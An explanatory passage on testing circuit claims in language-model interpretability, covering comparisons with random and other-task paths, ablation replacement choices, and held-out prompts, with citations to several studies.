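Removing any part of a network can do some damage, so a report needs to compare the part with random ones of equal size. For a path, these are random paths with the same start and end and the same number of attention, feed-forward and skip steps. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) make this comparison a statistical test, for example of whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than 90% of random circuits. To find unnecessary connections, they also add random paths to a circuit and check whether removing one of its original connections has more effect than removing an added one. In two of the circuits they examined, removing 20% of the connections had little effect.

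Removing a path may easily do more damage than removing a random one, because most random paths do almost nothing. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. On the name task, cutting those connections lowered the median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting equally many random ones left it at 0.98. A harder comparison uses components that matter for a different task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this comparison for six tasks in five models, with circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward steps. Removing most of the circuits did more damage than removing random sets matched in size and type. But when they chose the components by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.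 Identifying those important components therefore revealed little about how the model did that task in particular.

The report should give the results of keeping only the path, removing it, and removing it together with its likely backups. In the max example, keeping only p preserves the full output of 1.1, removing p lowers the output by 0.1, and removing both p and q lowers it by 1.1. These figures assume that removed values are replaced with zero. The report should state the replacement value and whether the test replaced whole nodes or single connections. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that both choices changed the score of the handmade circuit for the name task, which was originally 87%.

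The tests should also cover several inputs that the researcher didn't use to find the path. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports a claim about the prompts tested, and doesn't show that the chosen components are the only ones that could explain the behaviour. The spread of results matters as well as the average, because opposite changes on different prompts can cancel out when averaged, as path weights can.
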